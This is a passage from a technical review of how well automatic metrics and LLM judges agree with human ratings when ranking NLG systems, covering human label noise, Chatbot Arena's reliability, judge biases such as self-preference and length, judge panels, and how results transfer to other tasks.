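All these methods treat the human averages as the standard, but human averages contain errors too. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Johnny Wei and Robin Jia define a system's true quality as the average of an infinite number of human judgments. A real evaluation uses a finite sample, so its result is right on average but varies from sample to sample, which makes it an *unbiased, high-variance* estimator. A metric gives a system almost the same score on every large sample of text, but that score can be consistently wrong, so the metric is a *biased, low-variance* estimator.

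The variance of human judgments is large. In WMT's 2019 data, single ratings on the 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of about 29. If all ratings are independent, this is how often a human evaluation would put the worse of two systems first:

| Ratings per system | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 23% |
| 600 | 27% | 4% |
| 1,600 | 16% | 0.2% |

Wei and Jia split a metric's error into bias, variance and label noise separately for each pair of systems. For one pair, let *h* be the chance that a human evaluation picks the worse system, and *m* the chance that the metric, on a new sample of text, departs from its usual answer. If its usual answer is right, it disagrees with the human evaluation with probability

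*m* + (1 − 2*m*)*h*.

If its usual answer is wrong, the probability is

1 − *m* − (1 − 2*m*)*h*.

In the second formula, the 1 is the *bias*, the terms in *m* alone are the *variance*, and the terms in *h* are the *label noise*. With *h* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.05, the metric disagrees with the humans 14% of the time if it is usually right and 86% of the time if it is usually wrong. Label noise increases the disagreement in the first case and reduces it in the second.

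The results below are averages over the 1,324 translation pairs and 136 summarisation pairs. The human rows show how often one human evaluation would disagree with another of the same size.

| | Observed error | Label noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: humans | 6.5% | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Translation: BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Summaries: humans | 6.7% | 2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
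| Summaries: ROUGE | 29.6% | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |

As with ROUGE, most of BERTScore's error is bias. Label noise has little effect on the measured error because it is concentrated on pairs of systems that are close in quality. The metrics are also unsure or often wrong on these pairs, so the noise makes wrong predictions look right nearly as often as it makes right predictions look wrong.

Wei and Jia estimate that BERTScore, which has a bias of 8.6%, is as accurate as a human evaluation with about 600 judgments per system. A team that can collect only 200 would, on average, rank translation systems more accurately with BERTScore. When a metric and a small human evaluation disagree, the human evaluation may therefore be wrong. At WMT in 2020, the first human evaluation of one pair of systems contradicted most metrics, but a second, manual evaluation supported the metrics.

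Wei and Jia argue that metrics also have an advantage over human ratings when two systems are close. Even an annotator who always gave a translation the average of many people's scores would need at least 10,000 judgments to detect a one-point difference reliably, because translations vary so much in quality. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were within three points of each other. In more than half of the system pairs with no significant difference in human ratings, the difference in BERTScore was significant.

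A significant difference in BERTScore shows that the metric would rank the two systems the same way again, but the ranking could still be wrong. If a metric's biases are equally large for all pairs of systems, a small gap in quality makes both the metric and the human evaluation less accurate and gives neither an advantage. The metric gains an advantage only if its biases are smaller for similar systems, which is plausible for two versions of one model but not for unrelated models that happen to be close in quality.

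The argument also doesn't carry over to summaries, where no metric came near the accuracy of the expert raters at any number of judgments. And it depends on human ratings being unbiased. Wei and Jia acknowledge that professional linguists and crowdworkers score translations differently. They cite Markus Freitag and colleagues, who found in 2021 that metrics can agree with professionals more closely than crowdworkers do. If professionals are right, the crowdworkers' averages have a bias that more ratings would not remove.

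### The highest correlation a perfect evaluator could reach

Random error in the human averages puts a ceiling on the correlation. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives it for averaged opinion scores. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of σ<sub>*q*</sub>, single ratings of a system have a standard deviation of σ<sub>*r*</sub>, and each system receives *n* ratings, an evaluator that knew the true quality would reach an expected correlation of about

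σ<sub>*q*</sub> / √(σ<sub>*q*</sub>² + σ<sub>*r*</sub>²/*n*).

This has the same form as the spread formula, but the error is now in the human scores. For translation systems with a spread of 3 points and ratings that vary by 29 points, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.97 with 1,600 ratings per system and 0.72 with 100. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.70 would look mediocre in both cases, but with 100 ratings per system it would be close to the ceiling.

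Researchers can also estimate the ceiling by repeating the human evaluation. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows that the square of the ceiling estimates the correlation between two rounds of human ratings. If two rounds have a correlation of 0.81, the estimated ceiling is 0.90. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.85 would then match the original ratings better than the second round does, but could still improve.

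A high ceiling shows only that the ratings are consistent. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with the two groups of people who rated the 1,600 summaries in SummEval. Across the four qualities they rated, the judge's correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the three experts, but between 0.03 and 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Both groups' averages were reliable, with ceilings for coherence of 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowdworkers. Yet the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

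These correlations are over single summaries, but Narayanan also checked whether the ratings distinguished between systems. Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. A system-level correlation with the crowdworkers' averages would therefore have been almost meaningless, despite their high reliability. Narayanan does not explain why the two groups differed. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated twice and saw each other's scores before the second round.

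### When more than one rating is reasonable

Human raters can disagree without any of them making an error. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which one person could reasonably give more than one answer, because the instructions are vague or context is missing. For example, a sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Most rating tasks still make people choose a single answer.

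Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that researchers cannot recover. Suppose half of the raters are sure a comment is toxic and half are sure it is not. For another comment, every rater thinks both answers are reasonable and picks one at random. Both comments get 50% "yes" votes, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic would treat them differently. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying opinions only if the options cover every case, for instance by including a "maybe" for items where both answers are reasonable. They propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable instead.

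One study compared eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen with an alternative method. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh. A judge can rank lower by forced choice simply because it resolves doubtful cases differently from people. Averaging over many outputs would not correct this if one system produced more doubtful cases than another.

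A single coefficient can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond correlation*, found that when people disagree on a large share of items, a judge can match the majority answer about as well as people match each other, or better. As the share of items with consistent human labels grows, the judge's agreement with people falls well below people's agreement with each other. A mediocre judge can match human agreement on contested items because that agreement is low. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement and, where opinions legitimately differ, comparing the whole distribution of the judge's labels with that of people's labels. The same breakdown would help at the system level, since the judge's ranking of systems could depend mainly on one kind of item.

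### Criticisms of Chatbot Arena as a reference

Lushtaku and colleagues re-annotated 200 Chatbot Arena prompts by hand, and their agreement with the original voters had a kappa of only 0.2. With thousands of votes per model, however, random disagreement mostly averages out. If each Arena rating has a standard error of 10 points, the ceiling on an evaluator's correlation with those ratings is 0.99 across 21 models with a spread of 81 points, but 0.71 for a group of models with a true spread of 10 points. Voter noise therefore hardly limits the headline correlations, but it makes similar models much harder to compare.

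Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voters using a public set of 55,000 votes on 64 models. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two of three test models by five places in the ranking. Random votes pull all win rates towards one half without favouring any model, so these moves reflect how close the models' scores were and how few votes each model had, and more votes would reduce them.

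Deliberate manipulation does not average out. Zhao and colleagues found that a test model rose by four to nine places when 10% of its votes came from a dishonest developer. They showed that such a developer could often recognise its own model's answers. They also got 100 automated votes past the live site's bot checks, voting only for ties to avoid distorting the data.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises Chatbot Arena's policies. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private model variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best benefits from chance, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The paper's list of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a simulation, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. The paper also reports that two identical copies of a model, submitted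 for the study, scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, the organiser, disputed the size of this effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive. It also argued that the simulation's gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differ, and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error.

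A rough calculation supports the organisers on the size of the chance effect. A model with 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them, and choosing the best of those is a real improvement, at least by voters' preferences. The programmer Simon Willison considered an earlier reply inadequate because it did not address the unpublished scores, which let companies choose the variant that suits the site best. An error of 11 to 14 points has little effect on a correlation across models hundreds of points apart, but it can easily reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

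Other criticisms concern which models the votes cover:

- **Unequal exposure.** Some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.
- **Retired models.** The site had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. Their scores depend on older opponents and prompts, which makes comparisons with newer models less reliable. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.
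- **Different versions.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that the model on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. An evaluator's developer might then compare human votes for one version with automatic scores for another. LMArena said that it publishes results only for publicly available models.

Training on Chatbot Arena data could also inflate the agreement between automatic evaluators and voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which raising the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the gain was in an automatic judge's ratings rather than in human votes. But Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena users, so such training might raise a model's scores on both. The two rankings would then agree partly because some companies had more Chatbot Arena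 data.

Since 30 July 2026, Arena has shown automatic scores, called AutoEval, for models still waiting for human votes. It also launched a ranking that combines human preference with factual accuracy. Developers who want to validate an evaluator against human ratings now have to check that the scores they download come from votes alone.

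## How the result changes with the judge and its setup

A system-level correlation describes one judge used in one way. Changing the judge, its prompt or the method of turning its verdicts into scores can change the correlation a lot, even when the systems and human votes stay the same.

### Five judges on the same votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim had five language models re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine systems. Each battle consists of a prompt, two answers and one visitor's vote. The judges therefore read the same texts as the voters, which was not possible in most earlier comparisons with Chatbot Arena. The votes date from April to July 2025, exclude ties, and cover 33 of the 36 possible pairs of systems, with about 120 battles per pair.

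Each judge saw every battle twice, with the answers in opposite orders. A system won if the judge picked it both times, and any other result counted as a tie. Han and Kim then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's results and compared the resulting ranking with the voters'.

They measured agreement on single battles with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

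κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected if the judge and voter chose independently, each making each choice as often as they usually do. If they agree on 60% of battles and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2.

| Judge | Provider | Kappa | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
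|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

A random ranking would put 18 pairs in the wrong order on average, so Luna did only slightly better than chance.

Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8, because earlier studies had found that judges often err on single outputs but still rank systems well. The median kappa was 0.22, which fitted the prediction, but the median tau was 0.67 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.72), so the hypothesis failed.

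The researchers departed from their registered plan in two ways. After seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, they dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they had not opened the hosting account it needed. They also changed the rule for combining the judges to a majority vote. Neither change caused the hypothesis to fail. The majority vote played no part in testing it, and even a perfect sixth judge would have raised the median tau only to 0.78.

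The low kappas make the judges look worse than they are. The sample contains no human ties, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement, and a judge that ties in 15% of battles cannot reach a kappa above about 0.74. If the left and right answers win equally often, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter in about 70% of the battles in which it picked a winner, and Luna in about 54%. One visitor's vote is also a noisy standard, as Lushtaku and colleagues found when they re-annotated Chatbot Arena prompts by hand.

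The differences in tau are more troubling for anyone who relies on a single judge, although tau is a coarse measure with only nine systems. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie rates and the same agreement with voters, but placed their disagreements at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that covered 95% of its simulations. Tau alone therefore could not show whether a judge's errors favoured particular systems.

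The larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less than the small one did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test this. They also could not use the same reasoning settings for all judges. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain some or all of its poor result.

Collecting more verdicts from a judge that matched human voters poorly did not help much. On 23 pairs of systems, voters' win rates were at least 10 percentage points from 50%. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of these pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair, whereas it took 50 or more human votes to do the same on eight pairs. Even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts), Sonnet failed to reliably reproduce the preference on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

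### What a second judge adds

A developer without human ratings can repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of systems for which the voters' preference was statistically significant. They counted a judge's conclusion only if its preference was also significant. When they used two judges, both also had to prefer the same system.

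| Judge or judges | Conclusions reached, of 23 | Conclusions matching the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the voters', compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared. This supported a preregistered hypothesis, but the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's errors. Pairing Luna with another judge left a shared conclusion for only 35% of the comparisons. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite gained nothing, because they shared their one wrong conclusion. A developer who sees two judges agree can't tell whether the second has caught any errors or repeated them.

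The three judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. Where all three picked a winner, they all contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. A shared bias could explain this, but so could voters' mistakes, since even three flawless judges would all contradict a voter who picked the worse answer. If voters did that in 20% of battles, all three flawless judges would disagree with them 20% of the time, while independence would predict 0.8%. With one vote per battle, Han and Kim could not separate voters' mistakes from judges' mistakes. They did find signs that voter noise contributed substantially, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion at the level of system pairs, where such noise largely averages out.

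### System bias and decisiveness

Gera and colleagues measured how unevenly a judge treats systems, using their 48 judge configurations. For each pair of systems, they compared the win rate implied by the judge's scores with the win rate among Chatbot Arena voters. The judge's bias towards system *a* is the average difference over all its opponents *b*:

*B<sub>a</sub>* = mean over *b* of [WR<sub>judge</sub>(*a*, *b*) − WR<sub>human</sub>(*a*, *b*)].

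If voters give a system an average win rate of 50% and the judge gives it 60%, its bias is +0.10.

Some judges prefer the stronger system more consistently than voters do, and this formula would count that general tendency as bias towards particular systems. Where voters preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this *decisiveness* and describe it by fitting a curve, the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. An α of 1 leaves human win rates unchanged, an α of 2 turns 80% into 90%, and an α of 4 turns it into 97%. An α below 1 means the judge is less decisive than voters.

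A judge's decisiveness alone doesn't change which system wins a pair, and a more decisive judge needs fewer outputs to identify the winner. Gera and colleagues therefore subtracted the effect of decisiveness before calculating each judge's overall bias, δ, which is the standard deviation of the remaining biases across systems. The examples below all use Bradley–Terry rankings.

| Judge and response format | Tau | Decisiveness α | Bias δ |
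|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, five-step grade | 0.82 | 4.76 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability of "yes" | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3 70B, comparison with an anchor | 0.63 | 1.82 | 0.132 |
| Mistral Large, probability of "yes" | 0.37 | 1.17 | 0.123 |

Across all 48 configurations, tau had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with bias, while decisiveness and bias were almost uncorrelated. The small Llama model was the least biased but also the least decisive, and it ranked systems less well than Qwen. These correlations are across judges, so they do not show that making a given judge more decisive would improve its ranking.

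Many judges shared the same biases. Most overrated Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They underrated an older version of GPT-4, which voters ranked 27th but whose median rank among the judges was 38th.

### Preference for related models

A judge may favour its own answers or those of other models from the same provider. Han and Kim measured this by comparing each judge's verdicts with the votes in battles where exactly one system came from a given provider. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each judge scored that provider's systems than voters did, counting a tie as half a win. The last column is the average of the five judges.

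| Systems' provider (voters' ranks) | Opus | Sonnet | Haiku | Luna | Flash-Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (1, 4) | +8.1 | +9.1 | +12.6 | −11.4 | +15.5 | +6.8 |
| OpenAI (2, 3) | −1.9 | +0.2 | +9.9 | −7.4 | +12.5 | +2.7 |
| Alibaba (5) | −19.0 | −16.9 | −3.2 | −14.5 | −6.2 | −12.0 |
| Mistral (6) | −15.9 | −15.4 | −6.6 | −12.5 | −10.5 | −12.2 |
| Anthropic (7, 8, 9) | +10.1 | +7.2 | −10.4 | +24.5 | −11.0 | +4.1 |

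Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite scored their own provider's systems higher than voters did. Haiku did the opposite, and Luna mainly favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its own provider, OpenAI.

How much a judge's favouritism distorts its ranking depends on where voters place the systems it favours. Flash-Lite overrated Google's systems more than any other judge did, yet it had one of the two best rankings, because voters also placed those systems high. Flash-Lite and Haiku erred in nearly the same way, overrating the systems that voters liked most and underrating the ones at the bottom. This looks more like decisiveness than bias towards a provider. Unlike Gera and colleagues, Han and Kim did not correct for decisiveness. Luna favoured the three systems that voters ranked last, which explains much of its low tau. Opus and Sonnet made a milder version of the same error, ranking Claude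 Opus 4 fourth where voters ranked it seventh.

Arena published its own analysis in September 2026, which Han and Kim summarise. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, including some in which the judge had written one of the answers. Most favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Noisy votes would lower that figure, so the judges were not necessarily wrong in the other 39.4% of these battles. The analysis did not examine system rankings.

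Whether a judge favours itself can depend on the prompt. Gera and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B overrated its own answers by 0.14 when it gave a score out of 100 and by 0.15 when it gave a five-step grade, but not when the score was the probability it gave to "yes". GPT-4o mini showed no significant preference for itself in any format. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that greater ability did not protect against self-preference.

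Some reported self-preference may come from a judge's inability to solve hard problems. Such a judge may accept a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so choosing its own wrong answer is not enough to show favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied a baseline correction to 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

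### Preference for longer answers

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, which biases comparisons between systems when one usually writes more than another. Dubois and colleagues showed this by telling the same GPT-4 Turbo model to be concise or detailed. Its AlpacaEval win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

Their length-controlled version of AlpacaEval uses a logistic regression to estimate how much of each win is due to length. For system *m*, anchor *b* and instruction *x*, the regression sets the log odds that the judge prefers the system's answer to

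(θ<sub>*m*</sub> − θ<sub>*b*</sub>) + φ<sub>*m*</sub> tanh(Δ/*s*) + (ψ<sub>*m*</sub> − ψ<sub>*b*</sub>)γ<sub>*x*</sub>.

The θ terms represent the two models' general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term, in which γ is the instruction's difficulty, allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities to get the corrected win rate.

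Suppose a system is as good as the anchor, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.5, the length term is 0.5 × tanh(1), or 0.38, and the uncorrected win rate is about 59%. Removing the term brings the win rate back to 50%. When the model was told to be concise or detailed, the correction narrowed its win rates to a range of 41.9% to 51.6%.

This correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.98, but in the comparison by Xu and colleagues it did not improve agreement on pairs less than 2 points apart. The regression also cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so a system whose longer answers are more informative may score lower than it should.

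### Response formats and aggregation

Gao, Liu and colleagues tried different ways of using the same judge on the same 18 systems. The table shows each way's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena when Llama 3.1 70B is the judge.

| Format and aggregation | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, median | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Separate scores, mean | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Separate scores, converted to wins, Bradley–Terry | 0.88 | 0.72 |
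| Two-way choice between all pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Two-way choice against one anchor, Bradley–Terry | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Five-point comparison of all pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | 0.84 |

On the AlpacaEval prompts, the first three rows use identical scores, so the correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.88 only because the way of combining them changes. Gao, Liu and colleagues explain that smaller open models give most answers very similar scores, so the systems' means and medians hardly differ. Converting the scores to wins keeps small differences between answers to the same prompt. If one system scores 81 and another 80 on most prompts, the first wins most comparisons, even if a few unusual scores reverse the order of their means.

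In the five-point format, the judge rates an answer as much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse. This format generally did worse than a simple choice, possibly because weaker models have trouble following complex instructions. GPT-4 Turbo was less sensitive to the setup. Without the five-point format, all its correlations on the AlpacaEval prompts were between 0.85 and 0.91.

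Comparing all pairs of 18 systems takes 17 times as many judgments as scoring each answer once. When Gao, Liu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of judgments, pairwise comparison kept some of its advantage for certain open models. It worked best when they used more prompts and made fewer comparisons per prompt.

Gera and colleagues also found that the response format mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. The average tau was 0.75 for scores out of 100, 0.74 for five-step grades, 0.71 for comparisons with an anchor and 0.68 for the probability of "yes". But the best format depended on the model. GPT-4o did best with an anchor (0.82), while GPT-4o mini did best with scores out of 100 (0.81) and reached at most 0.68 with an anchor.

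Converting scores to wins can also make a ranking much worse. Gera and colleagues used Mistral Large's probability of "yes" as its score, and its ranking had a tau of 0.73 when they averaged the probabilities but only 0.37 when they used a Bradley–Terry model. The probabilities in this format were mostly very close to 0 or 1, so the gap between two answers was often tiny. A Bradley–Terry model counts a lead of 0.9991 to 0.9990 as a full win, so it probably turned meaningless differences into wins and losses. The aggregation method had no significant effect on average across all the language-model judges, but it had large effects for particular judges.

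The numerical range of the scale can affect a judge's scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 people and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which also penalises scores that are uniformly too high or too low, although this would not affect a ranking. The result is therefore a reason to test the scale, but it does not show that 0–5 ranks systems best.

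### The choice of anchor model

Comparing every system with one anchor saves money, but some anchors are much less informative than others. If the anchor beats two systems on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero, and the win rates don't show which is better.

Less extreme cases lose information too. Suppose system A is 0.4 above system B in Bradley–Terry strength. Against an anchor as strong as A, A wins 50% of comparisons and B wins 40%. Against an anchor 3 units stronger than A, A wins 4.7% and B wins 3.2%. With 100 comparisons per system, the evaluator would rank A above B about 92% of the time with the equal anchor, but only about 70% of the time with the strong one.

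Xu and colleagues showed that the problem also arises with human votes. They used a public set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. For each of the ten most common models, they kept only the battles involving that model (the anchor), ranked the other models by their win rates against it, and compared the result with the usual ranking from all pairs. Tau ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, which, without ties, means that only 70% to 79% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The worst anchor was the GPT-4 Turbo version that AlpacaEval uses.

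Small samples explain part of this disagreement. The ten anchors had between 3,448 and 7,387 battles each, or roughly 55 to 117 per opponent if they had met all 63 other models equally often. But GPT-4 Turbo had the most battles and the lowest tau, so the number of votes cannot be the only cause. It was also one of the strongest models, and comparisons against it ranked models in the top quarter better than comparisons against any other anchor. Automatic evaluators could exceed these values. AlpacaEval compares every system with its anchor on 805 prompts, so its win rates contain less random error.

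The choice of anchor made less difference when a judge supplied the verdicts. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on 46 systems with 20 different anchors and listed taus from 0.67 for the weak model ChatGLM2 6B to 0.79 for Yi 34B, a model in the second-best quarter. They found no clear rule for choosing an anchor. WildBench averages results from three anchors and had a tau of 0.90, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for each anchor alone, but this takes three times as many comparisons. When Xu and colleagues instead picked an anchor at random for each AlpacaEval prompt, which adds no comparisons, tau was only 0.67 to 0.72.

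### Why a panel cannot average away a shared error

Developers can combine several judges into a panel to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. The idea goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The majority of nine independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would be right 90% of the time.

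Real judges are not independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes, and that no weighting of the judges could raise that to three. Choosing more varied judges may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Two judges that differed only in training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and different models still averaged 0.24.

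These studies measured errors on single items, but for a ranking the important question is whether judges share a bias towards the same systems. Suppose each judge's error on a system's average score has a shared part with variance σ<sub>*s*</sub>² and an individual part with variance σ<sub>*u*</sub>². Averaging *K* judges leaves an error variance of

σ<sub>*s*</sub>² + σ<sub>*u*</sub>²/*K*.

Only the individual part of the error shrinks as the panel grows. The table shows the effect on Pearson's coefficient, using the earlier formula with the spread of quality and each judge's total error variance both set to 1.

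| Judges in the panel | All errors independent | Half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The provider figures from Han and Kim show both kinds of error. Their five judges disagreed about Anthropic's systems, with scores ranging from 11 points below the voters' to 24.5 points above, and averaging the judges reduces the error to 4 points. All five underrated the Mistral and Alibaba systems, so the average is still about 12 points too low, and no weighted average with positive weights could remove that error.

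High agreement between judges can be misleading. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.99. One task asked for an investor pitch for a Chinese tutoring company. All three judges scored one answer above 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections, but missed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When Song and colleagues made the judges recall relevant facts before grading, Claude lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

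The 0.99 is also due in large part to the wide range of models, from those without instruction training to advanced reasoning models. The judges agreed on single answers partly because they used the same grading criteria. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the correlation between their scores fell to about 0.24. Giving them only a common list of headings, such as style and structure, restored 62% of the total agreement.

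A panel can still protect a developer from choosing a very poor judge. The majority vote of the five judges that Han and Kim tested had a tau of 0.78, lower than Haiku's and Flash-Lite's but higher than those of the other three. Without human ratings, a developer would not have known which of the five to choose.

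## Whether a validation carries over to new tasks and new systems

In Han and Kim's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked nine chatbots much as voters did. A developer who then uses either judge on summaries, or on next year's chatbots, assumes that this agreement will hold. It may not, because the task is different, newer systems write differently from those tested, or developers have started to optimise their systems for the evaluator.

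### Other tasks and languages

Shen and Wan (2023), in *OpinSummEval*, tested 26 automatic metrics on opinion summaries, which condense several customer reviews into one paragraph. Two annotators used four criteria to rate the summaries that 14 systems produced for 100 sets of eight Yelp reviews. The table compares three metrics' system-level Kendall's taus on this task with their results on other tasks. The translation figures are Wei and Jia's error rates converted to tau, and the news figures come from Deutsch, Dror and Roth.

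| Metric | Translation | News summaries (SummEval) | Opinion summaries, range over four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | – | −0.24 to 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | – | 0.45 | −0.29 to −0.02 |
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.00 to 0.38 |

If an evaluator ranked 14 systems at random, its tau would fall between −0.39 and 0.39 about 95% of the time. The last column therefore gives no good evidence that any of these metrics tracks the human ratings. The columns use different systems and raters, and a narrower spread of quality could explain part of the drop. But other evaluators did well on the same 14 systems. ChatGPT, used as a judge, had taus between 0.56 and 0.62.

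Grammatical error correction mostly has its own metrics. One of them, GLEU, adapts BLEU by penalising word sequences that a system should have changed but left alone. Kobayashi and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.85 between GLEU and human rankings of 12 neural systems. Counting shared words may work better for error correction than for summarisation because a corrected sentence keeps most of its original words, whereas two good summaries of the same reviews can have few words in common.

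Results also differ between languages. Without outliers, YiSi-2 did well on Gujarati–English at WMT in 2019 but failed completely on English–German.

Newer judges' agreement with human rankings also varies between tasks. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes a judge for one of the contests at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In one task, systems wrote questions that a reader should ask about a news article, and in the other they wrote a report to help the reader decide whether to trust the article. The judge's tau with the human ranking was 0.68 for the questions (33 systems, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.79) and 0.87 for the reports (26 systems, 95% interval 0.79 to 0.92). The intervals barely touch, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

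The best judge can change even when the task and the criterion stay the same. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) compared ten language models on how well they graded the completeness of summaries in three datasets. These are Kendall's taus for three of them, measured on single summaries:

| Judge | SummEval | UniSumEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.10 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
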